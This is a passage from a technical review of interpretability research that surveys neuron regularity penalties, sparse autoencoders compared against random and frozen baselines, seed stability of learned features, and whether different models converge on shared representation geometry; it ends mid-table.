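This score has several weaknesses. A weight that hardly affects the image passes as easily as one that changes it meaningfully. A network that no longer draws a recognisable skull would score 0 however well organised it was. The score also depends on the scale of the weights. If a neuron outputs its input unchanged, multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the image the same, but a fixed change to an outgoing weight then has 10 times the effect. The same freedom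 to rescale made cosine similarities arbitrary in the recommender model.

The role of human choice remains untested. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models choosing the images. Comparing the resulting networks with the human-bred ones could show whether human taste matters, but the researchers aimed to recreate the conditions of the original search, not the quality of its representations.

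### A penalty that favours regular neurons

Two of the researchers behind the original comparison, Lehman and Stanley, have since helped to develop a way of making gradient descent produce more regular neurons. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train a small autoencoder alongside the main network. They call it a unified factored organizer, or UFO. It compresses each neuron's picture to two numbers. The main network then minimises

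$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the error in the image and $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the autoencoder's average squared reconstruction error. Each picture is first scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, so the main network can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking its activations. The autoencoder learns only from the pixels that it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it might adapt to irregular neurons instead of putting pressure on them to change.

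Sheppard and colleagues trained networks to draw the butterfly with and without this penalty. The successful networks with the penalty had more symmetric neurons, though the network trained without a penalty also had some. In another version, the autoencoder compressed how a whole layer responds to one pixel, and many neurons then showed the butterfly's main shape. The results varied with the random seed, and some networks drew the butterfly badly.

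These networks show that gradient descent can produce fairly regular neurons without breeding. But the penalty directly rewards pictures that are easy to compress, so regular pictures alone don't show that the network is better organised. The network trained to compress individual neurons also had many redundant ones, and redundancy is part of what Kumar and colleagues mean by fracture. They had warned that compression isn't the same as factoring, because the most compact way to draw a skull might not include a separate control for the jaw. Weight sweeps would be a better test of whether the penalty produces such controls.

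Sheppard and colleagues also tested the penalty on division modulo 97, to measure whether it helped a transformer to generalise. They trained on half the division problems and counted the steps until accuracy on the other half reached 99%. For comparison, they used autoencoders that kept their random starting weights. The table shows the median over eight runs, all with weight decay.

| What the autoencoder compresses | Trained autoencoder | Fixed random autoencoder |
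|---|---|---|
| Each neuron across problems | 48,000 | 92,000 |
| Each attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 7 of 8 runs failed |
| A layer's neurons for one problem | 31,000 | 41,000 |
| A layer's attention weights for one problem | 13,000 | 33,000 |

With weight decay alone, the median was 98,000 steps. The trained autoencoders helped in every version, by a factor of up to 12. Some of the random autoencoders also helped, so part of the benefit comes from forcing the activations through a narrow bottleneck, even one that has learned nothing about regular patterns.

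Compressing individual neurons is the version closest to the original idea from Picbreeder, and it helped least. Without weight decay, only one of its eight runs generalised within 4 million steps. The experiment therefore supports penalties on internal representations in general more than it supports the idea that each neuron should be regular.

### From one picture to language models

Kumar and colleagues treat the skull as an analogy for everything a large language model can do. Just as the trained network draws a perfect skull from disorganised parts, a language model might answer well without a unified understanding of the subject.

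The analogy is weakest on training data. The skull network sees every pixel during training, so nothing penalises it for drawing the two sides separately. A language model has to handle new text, and it sees many examples of the same regularity. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many different skulls might lead a network to represent their symmetry once, and suggest this as a future experiment. Sheppard and colleagues similarly suggest that language models may have unified representations of topics with plenty of data and fractured representations of others.

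The evidence from language models is mostly behavioural, and much of it is old. GPT-3, a model from 2020, added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly in all three trials, but when asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but not the words in those positions in a sentence. Sheppard and colleagues cite a more recent example, in which GPT-5's ability to follow instructions dropped by 18.3% when the prompts changed in ways that didn't affect their meaning.

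Such errors don't show that a model has separate mechanisms for the same task. GPT-3 could have used one mechanism for all addition but passed it badly encoded numbers when the sentence was about animals. GPT-4o could have used one mechanism for replacing items, with its tendency to produce grammatical sentences interfering when the items were words. Kumar and colleagues also argue that correct answers don't rule out fracture, since the trained skull network makes no visible mistakes. If so, behaviour alone can't show whether fracture is present.

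Studies of the models' internal workings are more relevant, but their evidence is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which language models did arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each covering only some cases. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers represent independent parts of their data in subspaces at right angles to one another. Those subspaces need not line up with individual neurons, so looking at one neuron at a time could miss them.

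## Sparse autoencoder features in trained and random networks

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. One explanation is that the network stores concepts as directions that outnumber its neurons and don't line up with them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a popular tool for finding these directions. But SAEs have strong inductive biases, and they will produce a list of directions from any set of vectors, including the activations of an untrained network.

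### Superposition and sparse codes

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network's activation vector $x$, with $n$ entries, is approximately a sum of features,

$$x \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j,$$

where the number of features $m$ is much larger than $n$. Each $f_j$ is a fixed direction, and $a_j \ge 0$ is the strength of that feature on the current input. Only a few strengths are above zero at a time.

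Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first is active, with strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero gives the correct strengths. When the first two are both active with strength 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0. When all three are active with strength 1, the vector is zero. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active together.

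An SAE tries to recover the features and their strengths from the activation vectors alone. It computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Researchers call these entries latents. The direction $d_j$ is the SAE's estimate of a feature, and all the directions together form its dictionary.

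In the original version, $\sigma$ is a ReLU, and training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j.$$

The penalty sets weak latents to zero and shrinks the others. If one latent has to reproduce a feature of strength $a$, its best value is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. Training also keeps every direction at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking its latents and lengthening its directions.

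A top-k SAE replaces the penalty with a hard limit, keeping the $k$ largest latents for each input and setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so inputs use $k$ latents on average. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent.

Sparsity is itself an inductive bias. An SAE with more latents than dimensions could reconstruct its inputs perfectly in countless ways, and the sparsity penalty favours those with few active latents. These latents don't always match the true features. In the three-feature example, reproducing (0.5, 0.87) takes two latents with a total strength of 2, but a spare latent pointing at 60 degrees could do it alone with strength 1, at half the penalty. If the two features often occur together, the SAE can lower its loss by using one latent for the pair.

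Sparsity makes the dictionary identifiable under strong conditions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed et al., 2025) adapts a theorem about vectors that are exact weighted sums of at most $k$ of a dictionary's $m$ directions. If different sets of weights always give different vectors, any two dictionaries of this kind that perfectly reconstruct a suitable set of examples are the same, apart from the order and scale of their directions. The theorem uses $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples, which is about $3.6\times10^{16}$ for 16,384 latents with only two active at a time. Real SAEs also never reconstruct their inputs perfectly. The theorem explains how sparsity could single out one dictionary, but it doesn't show that a trained SAE has found it.

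### Language models with random weights

If SAE latents reflect what a network has learned, they should lose their meaning when its weights are random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained top-k SAEs on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. They compared the trained network with four alternatives:

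- The same network with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance.
- The same, but with the trained embeddings kept. These are the vectors that the network looks up for each token (a word or a piece of one).
- The network at its original random starting point, before any training.
- A noise control, with trained weights but a fresh random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurred, so that the network had no way of telling which words it was reading.

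They then used a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to score 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. The model read passages that activated a latent and wrote a short explanation of it. It then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in other passages activated the latent. Chance performance gives a score of 0.5.

For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the interpretability scores of the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. A high interpretability score is therefore poor evidence that a network learned the feature.

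Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many tokens activate a latent. If $p(v)$ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token $v$, its token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

The entropy of a latent's activation across tokens is 0 if it responds to a single token, and about 2.1 if it responds equally to eight. In trained networks, the entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness, because the noise control had high entropy at every layer even though nobody could explain its latents.

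Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the similar scores, and their toy models lend some support to each. One is that text is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given passage, and random layers preserve this. If $x = Dz$ for some sparse $z$, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has new directions $WD$ but the same sparse strengths $z$.

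The other explanation is that random networks make their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data in superposition and on Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. For the same reconstruction quality, the SAEs needed much less activity on the data in superposition. The gap was much smaller after both datasets had passed through a random two-layer network, because even the noise had become easier to describe sparsely. This could account for the good reconstructions, but it explains the interpretability scores less fully. To score well, a latent also has to respond to something in the text, and the noise control suggests that sparse activity without consistent tokens is not enough.

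Two earlier results, however, favour trained networks. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that automatic scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. This is compatible with the Pythia results, in which the smallest random networks also scored lower and the gap narrowed as the networks grew. Another group found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language. An unusual word is both rare and meaningful, but a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare. If so, random networks should do well mainly on data whose sparse components are things people can already name.

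### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from known features. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each had the same small chance of being active, with an average of 20 active per example. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, to match.

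The top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with cosine similarity above 0.8. The JumpReLU SAE and the Matryoshka SAE, which uses nested dictionaries, did similarly badly.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute top-k's advantage to its stronger inductive bias, since a hard limit on every input leaves fewer alternative solutions. But that bias doesn't match the data, in which the number of active features varied and only about 9% of examples had exactly 20. BatchTopK's looser limit describes the data better, yet it still led to the wrong dictionary. The advantage of top-k may therefore come from how the hard limit guides training rather than from a more accurate assumption.

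The task is also hard enough that training can favour a wrong dictionary, because many wrong directions look useful on any one example. With 20 active features of strength 1, the dot product of an inactive feature's direction with the activation vector is typically about 0.45 in size. The average for an active feature is 1, and roughly 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would exceed it.

A second version of the data had more realistic feature frequencies, from about one example in 16 for the most common to one in 300,000 for the rarest. All four SAEs now explained about 71% of the variance. Top-k recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. The reconstruction could be this good partly because the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all activity. An SAE can therefore remove most of its error without learning the rest.

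Real features are probably also correlated, unlike these. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test, *SynthSAEBench*, in which features form hierarchies and some occur together. They found that one type of SAE with a more flexible encoder used the interference between features to improve its reconstruction without learning the true features. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAEs on this test with 20 active latents, top-k again did best, with an average cosine of 0.64 between a true feature and its closest latent, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

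### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

For their tests on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE. This asks whether the SAE's own training matters, whereas the Pythia experiments asked whether the language model's training matters. They used three baselines:

- The Frozen Decoder keeps its random starting directions, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
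- The Frozen Encoder keeps the random projections that determine which inputs activate each latent, and learns only the thresholds and the decoder.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and tested them in several ways. For probing, they took the single latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession or a language, and trained a classifier on it. For editing, they replaced some of the latents for one word with those for another. For instance, after a successful edit from Paris to Tokyo, the model says that Paris is in Japan but still says that its inhabitants speak French.

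The best baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for automatic interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the best baseline was not the same for every metric, as these averages over three seeds for BatchTopK show.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
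| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched full training on every measure. The Frozen Decoder nearly matched it on probing but was much worse at editing and reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues drew the decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they weren't completely random.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder, which did best at editing, still leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting value and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that value. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and even the closest of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with a given feature. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. With a minimum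 cosine of 0.95, the editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, a modest decline for such a tight constraint.

In an appendix, they compared full training with the frozen versions on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the methods perform equally well. On the later Gemma layer, every SAE, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 for editing, so that test could hardly have shown a difference between them.

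The scores are noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same SAE five times and calculated the smallest difference between two single scores that counts as reliable. This threshold was 0.016 for automatic interpretability and 0.035 for probing with one latent. By this standard, the gap of 0.03 in interpretability is small but probably real, while a gap of that size in probing could be noise. The thresholds come from a different SAE and don't include variation between training runs, so they are only a rough guide.

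Chanin also found that two standard tests of SAEs, both based on removing latents, could give worse scores as training went on. Among very similar SAEs, only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. The most reliable test of the latents themselves was a version of probing that used 113 data sets instead of 5.

Training therefore improves an SAE's score on most tests, but trained SAEs beat the baselines by much less than they beat chance. In probing, where guessing scores 0.5, the Frozen Decoder achieves 87% of the trained SAE's improvement over chance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by luck. They also found that the success of top-k SAEs on artificial data didn't carry over to real activations, where frozen top-k SAEs were also competitive with trained ones. If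 frozen SAEs can do well on these tests without finding features, the tests can't show whether a trained SAE has found them. A trained top-k SAE may still have found a language model's true features.

### Agreement between seeds

Retraining an SAE from a new random start shows which latents depend on that start. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two top-k SAEs on Pythia 160M with the same data in the same order. They paired latents across the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% in a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B.

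Latents without a counterpart often still had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87, but its cosine similarity with the latent it was matched with in the other SAE was only 0.10. An interpretable latent can thus be missing from an equally good SAE. Even across nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others.

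Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They found an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between paired directions for top-k SAEs, using the same language model but at a different place in it and with half as many latents. That average could include many poor matches, so it doesn't mean that 80% of latents were shared. Common latents were much more stable than rare ones, with an average of 0.96 for the most frequently active group and 0.51 for the rarest.

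The two groups also disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues found that top-k and BatchTopK SAEs were, after choosing the settings that gave each type its best consistency. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a sparsity penalty agreed more than top-k ones, even at the same level of sparsity. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) supports Paulo and Belrose. It used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and counted a latent as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of other runs. An SAE with a sparsity penalty and about 62 active latents had 81% stable latents and explained 83% of the variance. A top-k SAE with 64 active latents had only 52% stable latents but explained 89% of the variance.

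As with latent distances, a shared penalty could make runs agree even on the wrong features. In an artificial test by Song and colleagues with 16 features, a top-k SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true features, compared with only 0.63 for an SAE with a penalty. Disagreement between runs doesn't prove that they are wrong, either. In another test, SAEs with 160 latents for 80 features matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 but matched one another with only 0.77, because several latents could represent each feature and different runs kept different ones.

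Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 top-k SAEs to find out what the unstable latents were. Unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, punctuation and capital letters, while stable ones more often followed phrases or grammatical roles. Removing unstable latents did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many because they were active less often. Training for longer reduced instability, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

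Together, the unstable latents still occupied a similar subspace in every run, although their individual directions changed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 shared a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many different sets of latents can cover a plane that contains 20 feature directions, much as many rotated sets of axes can describe the same plane equally well. In such a case, the subspace is better to interpret than any one direction in it. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

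Seed stability also separates trained from random networks much more clearly than the interpretability scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic explanations could still score highly.

They also pooled latents from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained a new SAE starting from them. The new SAE was more stable than usual and explained nearly as much variance. This method requires training several SAEs first, so it doesn't show that one training run could achieve the same result.

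### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats these problems as ones of statistical inference. An interpretability method uses a finite number of activations to infer a simpler model, which is meant to answer certain questions about the network. The paper recommends that researchers specify the questions, the kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. They should then report how uncertain the explanation is, whether others fit equally well, and how it compares with explanations of a suitable null model.

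The comparison can be a simple test. Researchers apply the same method to $B$ randomised networks and count how many score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

$$\frac{1+\text{that count}}{B+1},$$

so if none of 100 random networks matches the real one, it is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The test changed the results of a standard analysis of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomised networks. It could distinguish probes for parts of speech only in the middle layers. The test measures what training the network added, so the other layers may still contain grammatical information. Much of this information is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, as single-token latents did in the Pythia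 experiments.

Choosing the simplest explanation that predicts a network's outputs doesn't always settle which explanation is correct. The paper illustrates this with a network that copies its input to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output, as does one that mentions only B, and the two are equally simple. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 turns the output on, which the explanation with only B can't predict. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation with only A in the same way.

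The paper recommends such interventions when a network has redundant pathways. For probes and SAEs, where many models can fit the same activations, it recommends restricting the explanations that researchers consider. An SAE's sparsity limit already does this, but the differences between seeds show that it often isn't enough. If several explanations remain, researchers should report the whole set instead of choosing one. For the unstable latents in GPT-2, they would report the subspace.

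These demands do not apply to exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. The paper points out that a benchmark of usefulness can also mislead if it has no null model, in response to the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to be useful.

### Replies from defenders

Defenders of SAEs have mostly accepted the results on random networks and blamed the scoring. *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion from when the Pythia results were new, contains several such replies. One commenter argues that single-token latents are the easiest to explain, because a language model only has to predict that the latent responds to that token. The commenter adds that all the examples from random networks in the paper's appendix were single-token latents.

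The discussion also quotes Anthropic's 2023 work on a one-layer transformer. When the transformer's weights were random, the SAE produced many latents for single tokens, such as "file" and "nature". Other latents responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for most of these. They concluded that training gives the network's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

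This reply fits the token entropies that Heap and colleagues measured, and they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks. It is less effective against the frozen SAEs, some of whose latents had abstract descriptions, such as words for kindness and other good qualities. Korznikov and colleagues took these examples from the highest-scoring of 200 latents, so they may not be typical. But the language model itself was trained, and its activations probably place related inputs close together, so even a random direction could pick out a group of them. On this reading, the meaning is real but comes from the language model, and training the SAE adds little to it.

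Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. The remaining disagreement is over what a dictionary represents. Paulo and Belrose regard it as one useful way to divide up the activation space and do not claim that it lists the features the model really uses. Song and colleagues reply that even a useful division is more useful if it stays the same across training runs, and they want researchers to report a consistency score for every SAE.

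## Whether different models converge on the same geometry

Training runs that differ only in their random initialisation still share an architecture, a training objective and a data set, and any of these could make their latent spaces agree. Comparing models that differ in all three is more informative. If a network trained only on photographs and another trained only on text place the same things close together, that arrangement is less likely to be a quirk of either network.

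### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that agreement between different models' representations exists and is growing. They propose that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and better models would recover more of the world that casts them.

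Huh and colleagues first tested 78 vision models on 19 classification tasks. The models that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images. The highest similarity was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 reflects noise or major differences.

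"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Every additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for models that do many tasks. Larger models are also more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Finally, networks tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency may grow with size. This tendency is itself an inductive bias, and if it drives the convergence, the shared structure reflects the world only to the extent that the simplest solution that fits the data is also the true one.

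A mathematical argument shows how images and text could lead to the same geometry. Suppose the world is a sequence of events, and a model learns which events occur close together in time. A common kind of contrastive training makes the dot product of two latent vectors approximate, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)},$$

where $P(a)$ is how often event $a$ occurs and $P(a\mid b)$ is how often it occurs near event $b$. If $a$ occurs 10% of the time overall but 40% of the time near $b$, the value is log 4, or about 1.4. Now suppose that every event has exactly one image and exactly one sentence. The probabilities are then the same for images and sentences, so a vision model and a language model learn the same dot products. These determine every distance and angle, and leave only the freedom to rotate or reflect the latent space.

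In a small test on real data, Huh and colleagues also derived one layout of colours from how often colours occur together in images and others from language models. All the layouts roughly matched how people perceive colours. In general, though, images and sentences don't correspond one to one. A photograph can't easily express a belief in free speech, and one caption can fit many photographs. More detailed captions increased the similarity between vision and language models, so missing information probably explains part of the difference between them.

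### Two measures of similarity

Two models usually have different numbers of latent coordinates, with no natural way to match them up. Researchers therefore compare how the same items relate to one another in each model.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of dot products. For $n$ items, subtract the average latent vector from each item's vector, and let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of items $i$ and $j$ in one model and $L_{ij}$ the same in the other. Then

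$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models using a table for each of the similarities between its representations of the same inputs. CKA is 1 if the two tables are proportional. Rotating a latent space or scaling all its coordinates equally doesn't change the score, but stretching a single coordinate can.

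Mutual nearest neighbours uses only the $k$ items closest to each item. If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the neighbours of item $i$ in models A and B, the score is the average share of neighbours in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

For example, suppose model A places six items on a line at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21, which makes three close pairs. Model B swaps the first two pairs, so the same items are at 10, 11, 0, 1, 20 and 21. Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so mKNN with $k = 1$ is 1. CKA is only 0.25, because the pairs are in a different order.

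Huh and colleagues chose mKNN after finding only a very weak trend with CKA. They argued that it may not matter exactly how dissimilar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. But their mathematical argument implies that all distances should agree, which is a much stronger claim than agreement on neighbours. Neither measure can show whether individual axes match, since rotations leave both measures unchanged.

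### Similarity by chance

Even two unrelated models score above zero on these measures. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) worked out how far above zero such scores are, and found that this can depend on the size of the models.

For nearest neighbours, the chance level is simple. Take one of an item's $k$ neighbours in model A. If model B is unrelated, this neighbour is equally likely to have any rank among the other $n-1$ items there, so the probability that it is again one of the $k$ nearest is

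$$\frac{k}{n-1}.$$

The chance level is 0.01 when $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}001$. It doesn't depend on the number of latent coordinates, so wide models have no advantage. Huh and colleagues reported a score of 0.16, about 16 times the chance level for a single pair of layers.

CKA and other spectral measures, which depend on all the dot products or correlations at once, instead have a chance level that grows roughly as $d/n$, where $d$ is the width of the representation and $n$ is the number of items. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so each item's dot product with itself is far larger than with any other item. The tables of dot products for two unrelated representations therefore look alike, because both have large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. For two independent representations whose $d$ coordinates are standard Gaussians, CKA is approximately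 $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 items, that is 0.11 for a width of 128, 0.5 for a width of 1,024 and 0.8 for a width of 4,096.

Related models have this problem too. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the true similarity between two representations and the number of items stay fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows.

Comparing many layers inflates scores further. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they often score every pair and report the highest value, as Huh and colleagues did. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 scores, while models with 24 and 32 layers give 768. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the chance level for 144 scores and 3.2 for 768. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but deeper models still have more opportunities for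 a high score. Larger language models tend to be both wider and deeper, so raw scores could rise with size even if the models had nothing in common.

### Calibrating with shuffled pairs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a null model that keeps the representations but breaks the link between images and captions:

1. Score every pair of layers on the correctly matched items and take the maximum, $T$.
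2. Shuffle the captions, using the same shuffled order in every layer of the language model.
3. Score every pair of layers again and take the new maximum.
4. Repeat the shuffling several hundred times, and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the maxima exceed.

The calibrated score is

$$\max\!\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, any score below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. The shuffled data must go through the same search over layers as the real data. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, scores for unrelated random data still rose with the number of layers.

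They then repeated the image–caption comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which gives 204 pairs. The table shows the correlation between a language model's performance rank and its similarity to the vision models. Unbiased CKA leaves out the diagonal of the similarity tables.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
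| Nearest neighbours, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in global similarity largely disappeared, though the remaining correlation of 0.45 is still moderate. The trend in shared neighbours hardly changed. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, so the dispute is only about whether global similarity grows as models improve.

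Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic hypothesis, because models that agreed on the whole geometry would also agree on neighbours.

They add that models don't agree on how far away the neighbours are. They tested this with a version of CKA that replaces the dot product with $e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $r$ is the distance between two items. A small $\sigma$ restricts the comparison to very close items. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the calibrated scores were about zero, and most model pairs were indistinguishable from chance. With $\sigma = 0.5$, similarity was above chance and rose with model capability before levelling off.

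The smaller value, $\sigma = 0.1$, may have been too narrow for a fair test. In the same Wikipedia set, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) measured an average cosine of 0.80 between an image and its nearest neighbour in one vision model. If the vectors have length 1, as in the original procedure, the formula gives such a pair a weight of about two billionths. The tables would then contain almost nothing except each item's similarity to itself, so the test could not detect any agreement on distances.

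### Spanning trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that comparing mKNN with CKA changes two things at once. mKNN is local and depends only on which items are neighbours, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could explain why the trend vanished under CKA.

To separate them, they needed a global measure that ignores distances, and they chose the minimum spanning tree. To build one, link the two closest items, then the next closest pair, and so on, but skip any link between items that are already connected. The tree is complete when every item is connected, which takes $n-1$ links. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the sets of links for the two models, the overlap is

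$$\frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{n-1}.$$

When items form two distant clusters, each item's nearest neighbours may all lie in its own cluster, but the tree has to include a link between the clusters.

You et al. applied the same calibration to the same numbers of models and images. Tree overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs and generally increased with model size, much like neighbour overlap. They conclude that models converge on which items are linked at both local and global scales.

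They then asked whether the models also agree on the length of the links they share. After putting each model's distances on a common scale, they gave every shared link the weight

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log r_A-\log r_B|}{t}\right),$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are its lengths in the two models and $t$ is a tolerance. If one length is 20% greater than the other, the weight is 0.83 for $t = 1$, 0.16 for $t = 0.1$ and practically zero for $t = 0.01$. The table shows how much of the calibrated overlap remained on average.

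| Tolerance $t$ | Nearest neighbours | Spanning trees |
|---|---|---|
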